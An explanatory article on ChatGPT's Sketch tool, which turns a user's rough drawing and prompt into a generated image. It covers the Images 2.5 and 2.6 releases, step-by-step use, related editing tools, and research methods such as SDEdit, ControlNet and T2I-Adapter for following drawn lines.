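# Sketch in ChatGPT: how a user's drawing becomes an image

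## What Sketch is and the image generator it belongs to

Sketch is a drawing tool in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The user draws rough shapes on a canvas inside the chat and can add a description in words. ChatGPT then uses the drawing as a guide to make a finished picture. OpenAI released Sketch on 8 September 2026, together with a new image model, ChatGPT Images 2.5 (Images 2.5 for short).

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says, "Sometimes the clearest way to explain an idea is by drawing it," and gives three examples: the layout of a room, the contour of an outfit that someone is still designing, and a funny doodle. Describing where a bed stands relative to the door, the window and the desk takes a long paragraph, and a reader may still picture it wrongly, while four rectangles show it. With an outfit, the hard part to describe is a line, such as the curve of a sleeve, when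 the user doesn't know the tailor's word for it.

OpenAI also told users that they don't need to be professional artists to use Sketch. In *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Images gets faster, with sharper details and more refined edits* (2026), the technology news site SiliconANGLE called Sketch "perhaps the biggest addition" of the release, but said it would probably be most helpful to people who own a stylus, such as an Apple Pencil, because drawing on a touchscreen is fiddly.

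### The model and the tool

An image generator is a program that makes new pictures on request. Its developers train it on a very large collection of pictures and text, from which it learns which words go with which shapes, colours and arrangements. OpenAI described this for an earlier generator in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025). It had trained its models on online images and text together, so that they learned how images relate to language and to each other. A drawing tool depends heavily on how images relate to each other, because it has to turn a wobbly outline of a cat into a convincing picture of one.

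Most people request an image with a prompt, the text that tells the generator what to make. The generator fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. For "a red armchair by a tall window", that includes details such as which side of the window the chair is on, how large it is, and whether the viewer sees it from the front or from above. A reference image is a picture the user supplies with the prompt to set some of these details in advance. It is often a photograph, for instance of a person whose face should be recognisable in the result.

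In Sketch, the drawing is the reference image. Users want the generated image to keep a rough drawing's arrangement, and perhaps its outlines, but not its shaky lines or empty background. This makes the drawing an unusual reference, because with a photograph of a face, users want nearly everything about the face to carry over. Later sections cover how a generator takes in such a drawing and how closely it should follow the drawing.

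Images 2.5 is a model, the trained program that produces the picture. Sketch is the part of the ChatGPT app where the user draws, and it passes the drawing to the model as a reference. Developers can use the model without Sketch through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's computers. OpenAI presented Sketch as a feature of ChatGPT only, so developers who want a canvas in their own app would have to build one. The API offers the new technology as two models. GPT-Image-2.5 Flare is faster and is the default for most purposes, while GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst takes longer and keeps tighter control of detail across edits.

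ChatGPT mostly doesn't show which model is behind the Sketch tool, and this has confused some users. On OpenAI's developer forum, below the announcement *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, a Pro subscriber asked how to make sure that the desktop app was using the new model. The subscriber had requested version 2.5 from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but Codex replied that the finished files were labeled version 2.0. Another user answered that, as far as they knew, only the API lets anyone choose Flare or Sunburst by name. These are users' observations and OpenAI may disagree, but they give reviewers reason for some caution in crediting a good or bad Sketch result to a particular model.

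### Five releases, March 2025 to November 2026

Sketch came fairly late in a quick series of image releases, and several of the earlier ones made a drawing more useful as input.

The series starts on 25 March 2025, when OpenAI built an image generator into GPT-4o, one of its language models, and made it the default in ChatGPT. Users could still reach the company's older generator, DALL·E, separately. The new model could transform a picture that the user uploaded or use it as visual inspiration, which was the important feature for drawing. OpenAI also said the model could handle 10 to 20 different objects in one image, while other systems struggled with about five to eight, and this higher limit helps with crowded drawings. Images often took up to a minute to appear.

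GPT Image 1.5 followed on 16 December 2025. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) reported that, when editing an uploaded image, the model more reliably changed only what the user had asked for and kept the lighting, the composition and people's appearance. Composition, the arrangement of things within the frame, is the main thing a rough drawing conveys. One of OpenAI's demonstrations was a six-by-six grid with a different item in each cell, including a beach ball, a steaming dumpling and a Canada goose. This task tests whether the model places things where the user wants them, though the user gave the positions in words rather than in a drawing.

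OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0*). It was the company's first image model with "thinking", a stage in which a model works through a request before it answers. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT Images 2.5 with ‘sharper details’ and ‘more precise editing’* describes it as a notable leap and lists its two levels, Instant and Thinking. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026), it was also better at composition, could make up to eight images from one prompt and could double-check its own output. Such a check could in principle catch a missing object, such as a third chair that the user drew but the first attempt left out.

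OpenAI introduced Sketch with Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026. It mainly claimed that the new model preserved the subjects of reference photos better than Images 2.0 did, and that it followed editing instructions more reliably over a long conversation, with earlier changes more likely to stay in place. A model that keeps a face from a photograph recognisable is not necessarily good at interpreting a crude sketch, and the launch announcement contains no measurements of either ability. OpenAI illustrated the improvements with sample pictures and videos and with praise from early customers.

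The newest release is Images 2.6, of 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) lists its main additions as GIFs, more precise editing and 50% faster generation; through the API, Flare at its low quality setting can finish an image in as little as six seconds. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.6 update can bring your photos to life* describes a change more relevant to drawing, which is that users can now upload a reference image once instead of supplying it again for every edit. If that works for drawings as it does for photos, the original layout could be preserved through many edits. ChatGPT now uses Images 2.6, so a drawing made today most likely goes to that version and not to the model Sketch launched with.

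### What else came with Images 2.5, and who has it

Sketch was one of four additions to ChatGPT that day, along with templates, comments and prompt sharing. Templates are ready-made starting points for common formats such as posters, flyers, merchandise and product photos. The user picks one and fills in the details, and ChatGPT may ask follow-up questions, for example about the visual style. Templates suit someone who knows the occasion but has no picture in mind, while Sketch is more for someone who already has one. Comments let the user place a note on a spot in an existing image and ask for a change there. With prompt sharing, someone who shares an image can include its prompt so that others can run it with their own photos. OpenAI's example was a portrait in the style of the 1980s.

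OpenAI also said the new model cut latency, the wait between the request and the picture, by up to 50% compared with Images 2.0. A shorter wait probably matters more with a drawing than with many other requests, because the first image made from a rough outline often misses something and the user has to redraw the sketch or reword the request.

OpenAI released Images 2.5 to users on every tier, including free accounts, in ChatGPT, its Work mode and Codex, on desktop, mobile and web. It is less clear which devices have Sketch. The launch announcement tells readers to type "@Sketch" in ChatGPT without naming a device. But OpenAI's release notes for the same day introduce the feature with the words "On mobile", and its help page on image generation describes drawing a sketch in the ChatGPT mobile app. The notes and the help page are more specific, so the phone app is the safest place to look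 for Sketch. This also fits SiliconANGLE's description of people drawing with a finger on a touchscreen.

Sketch's potential audience is very large. In September 2026 OpenAI counted more than 3 billion images a week from ChatGPT Images and its image models in the API. By 4 November the figure was 4 billion, an increase of up to a third in eight weeks, although the later count also names Codex and so may not be directly comparable. Both totals include images of every kind, so they give an idea of how many people could use Sketch but not of how many draw with it.

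### Drawings in ChatGPT before Sketch

Well before ChatGPT had a canvas, people drew on paper and uploaded photos of their drawings for it to turn into pictures. Journalist Amanda Caswell described doing this with her children's drawings in the Tom's Guide article *This viral ChatGPT trick turned my kids’ doodles into stunningly real images*, written after the GPT-4o generator had started a series of image trends. She photographed the drawings with her phone, without special lighting or editing. When she uploaded them from the phone, ChatGPT kept using the older DALL·E, so she emailed the photos to herself and uploaded them on her desktop computer, one at a time. Her prompt asked for a realistic version and for attention to the details.

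The results pleased her and her children, but not every attempt worked. A couple of times ChatGPT returned almost the same drawing with nothing realistic about it, and she had to ask again and name a detail she wanted kept, such as a crown. If the chatbot declined a request, she advised making the prompt more specific, for instance by asking for a plush toy version. One of her daughter's stick figures came back looking like something from a horror film, so she asked for a friendlier picture, like a children's television show.

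Other users wanted to draw in ChatGPT without switching to another program. In *GPT Canvas Expansion*, a suggestion on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for longer pieces of text, didn't help with visual ideas and that people had to sketch elsewhere. The user proposed a place to draw in ChatGPT with an image generator behind it, which is almost what Sketch became, and also wanted to be able to rework separate areas of the sketch afterwards. A second suggestion, *Shared visual annotation canvas*, came from someone who worked with architectural, product or technical images. To show ChatGPT where an element should move, this user had to export the image, add arrows or notes in another application, save it, upload it again and then explain which version counted. This user wanted to draw on top of an existing picture, which is closer to Markup, a separate ChatGPT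 tool, than to Sketch.

A built-in canvas mainly adds convenience. Users don't have to photograph a drawing, email it to themselves and upload it, and if they dislike the result, they can draw again in the same conversation. The drawing also has none of the shadows, creases and tilted edges of a phone photo, so the generator is less likely to misinterpret it. For someone who has an idea in the middle of a chat, this convenience may well determine whether they draw it.

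Sketch does less to fix the failures in Caswell's account. Overly literal copies and stick figures that turn sinister come from how the generator handles crude drawings, whether they are photographed or made on the canvas, so any improvement has to come from the model. Paper also has the advantages of being bigger than a phone screen and letting the user draw with a pencil, which is easier to control than a fingertip. A child's existing crayon drawing still has to be photographed.

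## From drawing to finished image, step by step

In a chat, a user can open Sketch by typing @ in the message box and selecting Sketch. This is the only route given in *Images in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for image generation. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out*, Graham Barlow used the menu instead, choosing Images and then Sketch, which was at the top of the options. Both routes open a drawing canvas inside ChatGPT.

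OpenAI documents Sketch only for the mobile app, but some people have used it on a computer. Barlow describes drawing with a finger or a mouse, and *ChatGPT Sketch turns your bad drawings into detailed AI images* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that The Verge drew a rough cat with a mouse and got back a realistic photograph of one. Both accounts date from launch day.

### The canvas and its controls

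OpenAI documents three controls on the canvas. The user can choose a colour, erase parts of the drawing and undo a stroke.

OpenAI's instructions don't mention brush sizes, a text tool, ready-made shapes, a fill tool, layers or zoom. They don't explain whether a stylus draws thicker lines under more pressure, or whether the user can load a picture onto the canvas and draw over it. The app may well have some of these features. The same help page describes a size slider and a redo button, but those belong to the editor for finished images, so they aren't evidence that Sketch has them.

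Without a text tool, users have to write labels by hand, and the model may copy the letters into the picture as if they were part of the scene. Colour is probably a better way to tell objects apart, because users can explain the colours in the prompt.

It is also unclear whether users can reopen a drawing after they finish it. Anyone who has put time into a drawing may want to take a screenshot before finishing it. If the drawing turns out to be locked, they can upload the screenshot as an ordinary image and try again with different words.

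### From the tick to the picture

When the drawing is ready, the user taps or clicks a tick, which was blue in Barlow's test. ChatGPT then fills in a prompt asking for the sketch to become a full image, and the user can add details before sending it. OpenAI doesn't mention this ready-made prompt in its own steps. It tells users to add instructions, such as the subject, colours and style, and then send the message. ChatGPT starts on the image only after the message is sent.

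It is usually worth editing the ready-made prompt, because if the user sends it unchanged, the model has to work out what the drawing shows from the lines alone and pick a style itself. OpenAI's example is a sketch of a house with the instruction "Turn this sketch into a watercolor painting of a red house surrounded by trees." The text describes how the drawn house should look and also adds trees that the user didn't draw, while the shape of the house comes from the sketch. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens when the drawing and the prompt conflict, for example when the drawing has one chimney and the prompt asks for two.

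A similar conflict can arise when the requested image and the drawing have different shapes. ChatGPT lets users set an image's aspect ratio, the proportion of its width to its height, with a picker or in the prompt. If someone draws on a tall phone screen and then asks for a wide banner, the model has to add something at the sides or move the objects. Users can avoid this by asking for an image with roughly the same shape as the canvas.

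A complex request may take a few minutes, and the user can keep using ChatGPT in the meantime. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, some users see animated dots and a Snake game while they wait. Images 2.5 did not change the limits on image generation, so each attempt to turn a drawing into an image presumably counts toward the same limits as any other image.

If the result is nearly right, the user can ask for changes in the conversation or open Edit mode. On the web, an Edit button appears over the image, and in the app the user taps the image. TechRadar lists five tools there:

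- Markup, for drawing on the image
- Comment, for placing an instruction on one spot
- Remove BG, which cuts away the background and leaves a transparent file
- Erase, for brushing over an object that should disappear
- Resize, for changing the aspect ratio

The names differ somewhat between versions of the app. OpenAI's mobile instructions, for instance, list a Remove control and a separate selection tool for highlighting an area. OpenAI also warns that highlights aren't always precise and that an edit may spread beyond the selected area, so a request to change the curtains could also shift the desk next to them.

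Edit mode saves each edit as a separate file, so the user can scroll back to any earlier version if an edit spoils the arrangement. All these tools work on the finished picture and leave the original drawing as it was. If several objects are in the wrong place, redrawing the scene may be quicker than moving them one at a time.

### Sketch, Markup, Comment and uploaded drawings

Images 2.5 launched with several easily confused tools for pointing at things or drawing them. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) separates tools for basing an image on a sketch from tools for showing where an image should change. Which to use depends mostly on whether a picture already exists.

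If there is no picture yet, Sketch is the right tool. The user draws the room, including the lamp, perhaps as a tall stick with a triangle on top next to the armchair, and ChatGPT makes the whole scene from the drawing.

If ChatGPT has already made the living room image and only a lamp is missing, Comment is the simplest choice. The user clicks on the empty corner, types "add a brass floor lamp here" and sends it. Barlow points out that the name is a little misleading, because people expect comments to be notes on an image, while ChatGPT treats them as instructions. A comment only marks a spot, so the user has to put any details about the lamp's height or shape in the text.

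Markup suits a user who also wants to show the lamp's height or shape. They can draw an outline on the existing picture, from the floor to just above the back of the armchair, and ask for a lamp of that size. *OpenAI запустила Images 2.6* (2026), a report from the Ukrainian technology news site InternetUA, describes the tool as a way to mark exactly which areas should change. People probably confuse Markup with Sketch because both involve drawing by hand. Sketch uses the drawing as the basis for a new picture, while a Markup outline guides a change to an existing one, and the user wants everything outside the outline to stay the same.

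The two overlap somewhat, since Axios mentions that people can also base edits on sketches. A user could presumably draw an unusual lampshade in Sketch and then ask ChatGPT to put that lamp into the living room from earlier in the chat. OpenAI's steps cover only making a new image, so the user would have to experiment.

Uploading is for a drawing that already exists on paper, such as a designer's pencil study of the lamp. The user photographs it, attaches the photo and writes a prompt. OpenAI's *Image generation in ChatGPT* (2025) demonstrated turning a sketch into an image more than a year before ChatGPT had a canvas. Five weeks after Sketch came out, Komando's *Turns a Napkin Doodle Into a Boardroom-Ready Flowchart in Seconds* (2026) still advised readers to photograph a diagram scribbled on an envelope and use a prompt to turn it into a professional flowchart. Photographing a drawing made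 during a phone call is quicker than copying it onto a phone screen with a fingertip.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* suggests using a photo markup tool on an image before uploading it, to draw attention to a certain area. This refers to the kind of editor included on many phones, not Markup in ChatGPT. In the lamp example, the user would photograph their living room, circle the empty corner in the phone's photo app and upload the result. Now that ChatGPT has its own Markup tool, they can probably skip the extra app.

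### An illustration: planning a bedroom

The following example is invented to show how a drawing and a prompt divide the work. It is not a record of a test.

Someone wants to see how a small bedroom would look with the furniture rearranged. They open Sketch and draw the room from above. A large black rectangle stands for the walls. A blue rectangle against the left wall is the bed, a short yellow line in the top wall is the window, and a small brown rectangle in the top right corner is the desk.

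The model can infer from this that the room has three things in it, that the bed takes up much more floor than the desk, and that the desk is close to the window while the bed is on the other side.

But the drawing leaves out a lot as well:

- **What the shapes are.** A blue rectangle could be a bed, a rug or a swimming pool.
- **Heights.** A plan seen from above doesn't show how high the window is or whether the bed has a tall headboard.
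- **The viewpoint.** The user wants to see the room as a person standing in it would, but they have drawn it as it looks from the ceiling. Unless the prompt asks for a different view, the model might well return a neat picture of a floor plan.
- **Materials, light and style.** Nothing on the canvas shows whether the desk is oak or steel, whether it is morning or night, or whether the result should be a photograph or a watercolour.

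The prompt has to cover these points, though it can be short. In OpenAI's *Creating images with ChatGPT* (2026), the company advises that one to three clear sentences are enough in most cases. For the bedroom, the user could replace the ready-made prompt with this:

"Turn this floor plan into a realistic photo of a small bedroom, taken at eye level from the wall opposite the window. The blue rectangle is a low double bed, the yellow line is a wide window and the brown rectangle is a desk. The colours are only labels. Use oak furniture, white linen and pale plaster walls, with soft morning light from the window."

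The first sentence sets the style and viewpoint. In the second, the user names the shapes and asks the model not to take the colours literally, because otherwise the image could easily have a blue bed and a yellow window frame. The last sentence describes the materials and light. The user hasn't mentioned the floor or anything on the walls, so the model will fill those in.

The user can also easily check the image against the plan. Seen from the wall opposite the window, the bed should be on the left, the window straight ahead and the desk in the far right corner. If the bed is on the right, the model has mirrored the room, and generating the image again is probably better than trying to repair it in Edit mode. If everything is in place but the desk is too dark, the user can fix that with a comment on the desk.

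The user could also avoid the change of viewpoint by drawing the room as it looks from the opposite wall, with the bed at the lower left and the window in the middle. The model could then keep each object roughly where it is on the canvas. This view is harder to draw, since the bed needs some perspective, and it shows floor distances less exactly. The plan is better for someone who mainly wants to know whether the furniture fits, although no generated image can replace measuring the room and furniture.

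### What has changed since September

The steps barely changed between 9 September and late October. The versions of OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT* from those dates give the same five steps and three controls, and differ only in that the later one tells users to "select" the checkmark instead of "tap" it. "Select" would also suit a mouse, but the instructions still begin with the mobile app. OpenAI's release notes up to 30 October list no further changes to Sketch. Tom's Guide's *Forget 100-word prompts*, a how-to from mid-October, also has the user draw a rough outline in ChatGPT and then refine the details.

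Images 2.6 followed in November. TechRadar counted only two new features in it, and neither changes the canvas. One lets ChatGPT make GIFs, short silent animations that usually loop. InternetUA reports that these can start from a simple sketch, and gives the example of a hand-drawn owl that the model turns into an animated character for videos or games.

To make a GIF, the user describes the movements in order. The model can then produce a sprite sheet, a single image containing successive frames of the movement, and ChatGPT joins the frames into a loop. Putting all the frames in one image probably helps keep the owl consistent, since the model doesn't have to start over for each frame.

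OpenAI hasn't published separate steps for animating a drawing from Sketch. The cautious way is to turn the drawing into a still picture first and correct it until the owl looks right, because a mistake in the owl's face is much easier to fix in one picture than in a dozen frames. The user then asks for a GIF in which the owl blinks, turns its head and returns to its starting position, so that the last frame matches the first and the loop doesn't jump.

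## Generators that tie the image to the drawn lines

An image generator can use a drawing in two main ways. It can treat the drawing as a map of the picture, so that edges in the result fall where the user drew lines, or it can use it, along with the prompt, as a description of what the user wants. Researchers developed the map approach on diffusion models, mostly between 2021 and 2023, and published their methods, so outsiders know in some detail how it works. The next section covers the other approach and what OpenAI's models do.

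### How a diffusion model makes a picture

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to pictures in many small steps until nothing of the original is left, and the model learns to undo the steps. It then makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

*Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) defines a single noising step, which amounts to this:

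$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_{t-1}$ is the picture before step $t$, written as a list of pixel values, and $x_t$ is the picture after the step. The noise $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is a list of random numbers, one drawn separately for each pixel value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number $\beta_t$ (beta), between 0 and 1, sets how much noise the step adds. If $\beta_t$ is 0.01, the step multiplies the picture by about 0.995 and the noise by 0.1, then adds the two.

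Developers don't have to go through the steps one by one, because many small doses of this noise add up to one large dose of the same kind. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) uses this to jump from the original picture, $x_0$, straight to any step:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The symbol $\bar\alpha_t$ (alpha-bar) is the product of all the factors $1-\beta$ up to step $t$. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as more noise is added. When it is 0.64, for example, $x_t$ is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise.

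In training, the program picks a picture and a step at random, computes $x_t$ and has the model estimate $\epsilon$. It then adjusts the model to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. The model also gets the step number and the prompt, so it learns which kinds of picture go with which words.

Stable Diffusion, the open model behind most of the work below, adds and removes noise on a compressed version of the picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this compression to save computing power while keeping most of the detail. Stable Diffusion turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so each cell stands for a patch eight pixels wide. Once the noise is removed, a decoder turns the grid back into pixels.

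Nothing in this process tells the model where to put things, apart from the words of the prompt.

### SDEdit: covering a rough painting with noise

Meng, He and colleagues showed in *SDEdit* (August 2021) how to add that information without training a new model. The user paints the scene in coarse strokes of colour. The program then adds enough noise to hide the hard, flat edges of the strokes, but not enough to hide the large patches of colour. An ordinary diffusion model trained on photographs removes the noise, producing an image that looks like a photograph and keeps those patches in place.

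The user's main choice is the starting noise level, $t_0$, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the result is the painting itself, and at 1 it is a random picture unrelated to the painting.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what happens in between. Suppose a mark is one unit brighter than its surroundings. The table gives the contrast that remains after noising, divided by the size of the noise, for a single-pixel mark and for the average over a patch of 100 pixels. Averaging over 100 pixels makes random noise ten times smaller.

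| Starting noise | Painting multiplied by | Noise multiplied by | Contrast ÷ noise, one pixel | Contrast ÷ noise, 100-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.96 | 0.28 | 3.4 | 34 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 13 |
| Heavy | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.3 | 2.9 |

With light noise, even a stray pixel stands out, so the model will probably keep the clumsy brushwork. Medium noise is the useful range. The stray pixel is hard to tell from the noise but the patch is still obvious, so the model has to generate new fine detail but not a new layout. With heavy noise, the pixel is gone and the patch is faint, so the model is fairly free to put something else there.

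Meng and colleagues measured the same trade-off on paintings of scenes such as bedrooms. As $t_0$ rose, the results looked more like real photographs and moved further from the painting's pixel values. They also proved an upper limit on how much the result can differ from the painting, and this limit grows with the starting noise. They found that $t_0$ values from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable paintings. They suggested that an interactive tool could make one picture with a value in that range, let the user choose whether to make it more faithful or more realistic, and narrow the range after each choice.

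At the time, the main alternatives to SDEdit were GANs, an older type of image generator. In one comparison, human judges found SDEdit's picture more realistic than a GAN's about 95% of the time.

SDEdit suits a painting much better than a line drawing. Meng and colleagues point out that an all-white image is so far from any realistic picture that only a large $t_0$ will help, which makes the result less faithful to the input. A few black lines on a white canvas are nearly as bad, because enough noise to remove the white will probably remove the lines too. SDEdit also tends to keep the drawing's colours, so the blue rectangle that stood for the bed in the previous section's bedroom plan would most likely become something blue, whatever the prompt said about labels.

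### ControlNet: a trainable copy beside the original

Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) introduced ControlNet that February, in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, to make Stable Diffusion follow an extra picture, such as a scribble or a stick figure in a certain pose. If the whole model is simply trained further on pairs of scribbles and photographs, it tends to memorise the new examples and lose much of what it learned before, because there are too few of them for a model that large. The largest collections for tasks of this kind hold about 100,000 pictures, some 50,000 times fewer than the collection used to train Stable Diffusion.

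ControlNet freezes the original Stable Diffusion model and trains a copy of part of it. Stable Diffusion removes noise with a U-Net, a network with two halves. The encoder shrinks the picture in stages from a 64 by 64 grid to an 8 by 8 grid, which captures the overall layout, and the decoder enlarges it again. Skip connections carry detail from each encoder stage to the matching decoder stage. ControlNet copies the 12 encoder blocks and the middle block, feeds the drawing into the copy, and adds the copy's output to the original U-Net's skip connections and middle block.

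For a single block, the formula is:

$$y_c = F(x;\Theta) + Z\big(F(x + Z(c;\Theta_{z1});\Theta_c);\Theta_{z2}\big)$$

- $x$ is what goes into the block, and $y_c$ is what comes out once ControlNet is attached.
- $F(x;\Theta)$ is the original block with its frozen parameters, $\Theta$ (theta). Parameters are the numbers that training sets.
- $c$ is the drawing, after a small network has converted it to the 64 by 64 grid.
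- $F(\ldots;\Theta_c)$ is the copy, whose parameters $\Theta_c$ start out equal to $\Theta$ but can change.
- $Z$ is a very simple layer that multiplies its input by some weights and adds a constant. ControlNet uses two of them, with parameters $\Theta_{z1}$ and $\Theta_{z2}$, and all of these start at zero.

Because of the zeros, everything after the plus sign is zero when training begins, so $y_c$ is exactly what the original block would have produced. The model makes good pictures from the start, but the drawing doesn't affect them yet. If the connecting layers started with random numbers, as is usual, they would send meaningless signals into the copy and could ruin what it had already learned before it learned anything about drawings. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in random layers, the results dropped to about the level of ControlNet-lite, a stripped-down version that replaces each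 copied block with a single new layer.

A layer full of zeros can still learn, even though it multiplies everything by zero. Training changes a weight according to how much the output would move if the weight moved, and for a layer that computes weight times input, that amount is the input. The input isn't zero, so the first correction gives the weight a nonzero value. After that, corrections can pass through the layer and reach the copy. In practice, the drawing starts to have an effect quite suddenly. In one training run, the model's images didn't follow an outline of an apple until step 6,133.

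#### Scribbles made from photographs

To learn from scribbles, the model needs many pairs of a scribble and its finished picture. Such pairs are rare, so Zhang and colleagues made the scribbles from the pictures. They used a program that detects the boundaries of objects to trace each picture, then roughened the tracing at random by varying how faint an edge could be and still count, deleting parts of the lines, and altering the shape and thickness of the rest. This gave them 500,000 scribbles with pictures and captions. According to Hugging Face's *Controlnet*, the model's description on a site that hosts AI models, training started from a ControlNet that could already follow clean edges and took as much computing as one A100 graphics chip does in 150 hours.

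They also left the prompt empty for half of the training examples, so the model had to recognise a house from its outline alone.

#### What twelve people thought of the results

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 20 hand-drawn sketches that the model had not seen. Five methods each turned every sketch into a picture. Twelve people, ten amateurs and two with artistic or design training, then ranked each sketch's five pictures from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

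| Method | Quality of the picture | Fidelity to the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| ControlNet | 4.22 | 4.28 |
| ControlNet-lite | 3.93 | 4.09 |
| Sketch-Guided Diffusion, normal strength | 3.21 | 2.31 |
| Sketch-Guided Diffusion, high strength | 2.52 | 3.28 |
| PITI | 1.10 | 1.02 |

Sketch-Guided Diffusion (2022) compares the edges of the unfinished picture with the sketch and nudges the picture towards it. At the higher strength, it gained about a point for fidelity and lost about 0.7 for quality, a trade-off similar to SDEdit's. ControlNet scored better on both.

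This is good evidence that ControlNet beat the older methods, but the study was small, and ControlNet's inventors designed it. They report 100 rankings per question, although 12 people ranking 20 sets would give 240. ControlNet's lead over ControlNet-lite is also smaller than the spread in the scores. A separate test with different prompts showed a clearer difference between the two. When the prompt was empty or didn't name the object, ControlNet-lite failed, but ControlNet still produced a sensible picture.

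ControlNet can also misinterpret a drawing, and the prompt may not correct the mistake. Zhang and colleagues show one input that the model apparently treated as farmland seen from the air. When they added the prompt "a glass of water", traces of the mistake remained.

### T2I-Adapter: a much smaller add-on

In the same month, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published *T2I-Adapter*, a lighter solution to the same problem. They argued that Stable Diffusion can already draw a car with wings, but that words are a poor way to specify where the wings go. An add-on therefore only has to translate lines into signals that the model already responds to, without learning to draw cars itself.

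The adapter is a small new network with no copied parts. It takes in the drawing at 512 by 512 pixels, reduces it to the 64 by 64 grid and then to three coarser grids, and computes a set of signals at each of the four sizes. The program adds these to the U-Net encoder's signals at the same sizes, and the U-Net then runs as usual. As with ControlNet, the original model stays frozen.

Hugging Face's *Efficient Controllable Generation for SDXL with T2I-Adapters* (2023) compares the two add-ons for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. SDXL has 2.6 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *T2I-Adapter-SDXL*.

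| | ControlNet | T2I-Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,251 million | 79 million |
| Share of SDXL's own size | about 48% | about 3% |
| File size | 2.5 GB | 158 MB |
| When it runs | at every denoising step | once per picture |

The last row matters most for speed. If a picture takes 20 denoising steps, ControlNet runs 20 times, while the adapter runs once and reuses its output. The gap in file size is smaller for the older Stable Diffusion models, but still large. The scribble version of ControlNet in Hugging Face's *sd-controlnet-scribble* is 1.45 GB, and the adapter is about 300 MB.

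The two methods are closer in training compute. Mou and colleagues trained an adapter on four V100 chips in less than three days, or under 288 chip-hours. The scribble ControlNet took 150 chip-hours on the newer A100, but it built on the clean-edge model, which had taken about 600.

Mou and colleagues also shrank the adapter from 77 million parameters to 5 million and found that it could still follow a sketch. That fits their argument, since a line drawing is mostly empty and leaves little to process. An add-on this small is attractive for a public drawing tool, and Stability AI's Stable Doodle used one.

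### The control-strength setting

Both add-ons add their output to the frozen model's signals, so a program can adjust the drawing's influence by first multiplying that output by a number. In the ControlNet formula, this number would multiply everything after the plus sign. At 0 the drawing has no effect, and only the prompt guides the image. At 1 the drawing has the influence it had in training, and above 1 it has more. The documentation for RBLN AI chips gives 1.0 as the default for ControlNet, with the drawing active from the first denoising step to the last.

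A second setting changes how long the drawing stays active. In Hugging Face's example, a value of 0.5 applies the adapter only in the first half of the steps. The early steps matter because a diffusion model settles the layout early. When Mou and colleagues split the denoising into three stages and switched the adapter on in only one of them, it had little effect in the middle or late stage. They therefore trained the adapter more on very noisy pictures. When Zhang and colleagues switched ControlNet off for the last half of the steps, the results no longer kept to the drawn shapes. Control in the early steps probably gives a loose resemblance, and control in the later steps is probably needed to keep the image to the drawn outlines.

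In *SketchingReality*, Bourouis, Bessmeltsev and Gryaditskaya (2026) looked for the best strength for real drawings. They tried six strengths between 0.2 and 1.2 on freehand scenes that people had drawn from memory after seeing a photograph, and also asked seven people to choose among results at different settings. For ControlNet, the best values were 0.4 to 0.6, roughly half the default.

Their measurements include FID, which shows how much a set of generated pictures differs from real photographs. Lower scores are better. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, ControlNet's FID was 136 at the best setting and 143 at full strength. With SDXL, its FID depended much more on strength, rising from 162 at a strength of 0.2 to 244 at 1.2.

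More surprisingly, full strength also made the pictures match the sketches less well. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, a score for how similar the two are in content fell from 1.14 to 0.67. The score compares what they depict, not where each line runs. If the model follows a misshapen drawing of a bear too closely, the result may stop looking like a bear, which would explain the drop.

OpenAI's instructions for Sketch don't mention a strength setting, so users who want the image to follow their drawing more or less closely have to ask for that in the prompt.

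### Why these models copy a beginner's wobbles

These generators have trouble with amateur drawings mostly because of their training pairs. For its sketch adapter, Mou's team ran an edge detector over 164,000 photographs and used the output as the sketches. Every line in these sketches lies exactly on an edge in the photograph, so the model learns to put an edge wherever there is a line.

A beginner who draws a window freehand means the frame to be straight, but the line wavers. Nothing in the drawing marks the wavering as an accident, so the model may well produce a window with a warped frame. If the beginner draws a door at half its proper height, the room in the image gets a tiny door.

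ControlNet's random roughening helps only partly. It prepares the model for the gaps and thick lines common in quick drawings, but the remaining lines still follow the photograph's true edges, so their positions and proportions are accurate. People's drawings also differ from photographs in ways that no edge detector would reproduce. Bourouis and colleagues describe a sketch in which one strip of vertical strokes stands for grass and a few simple trees stand for a forest.

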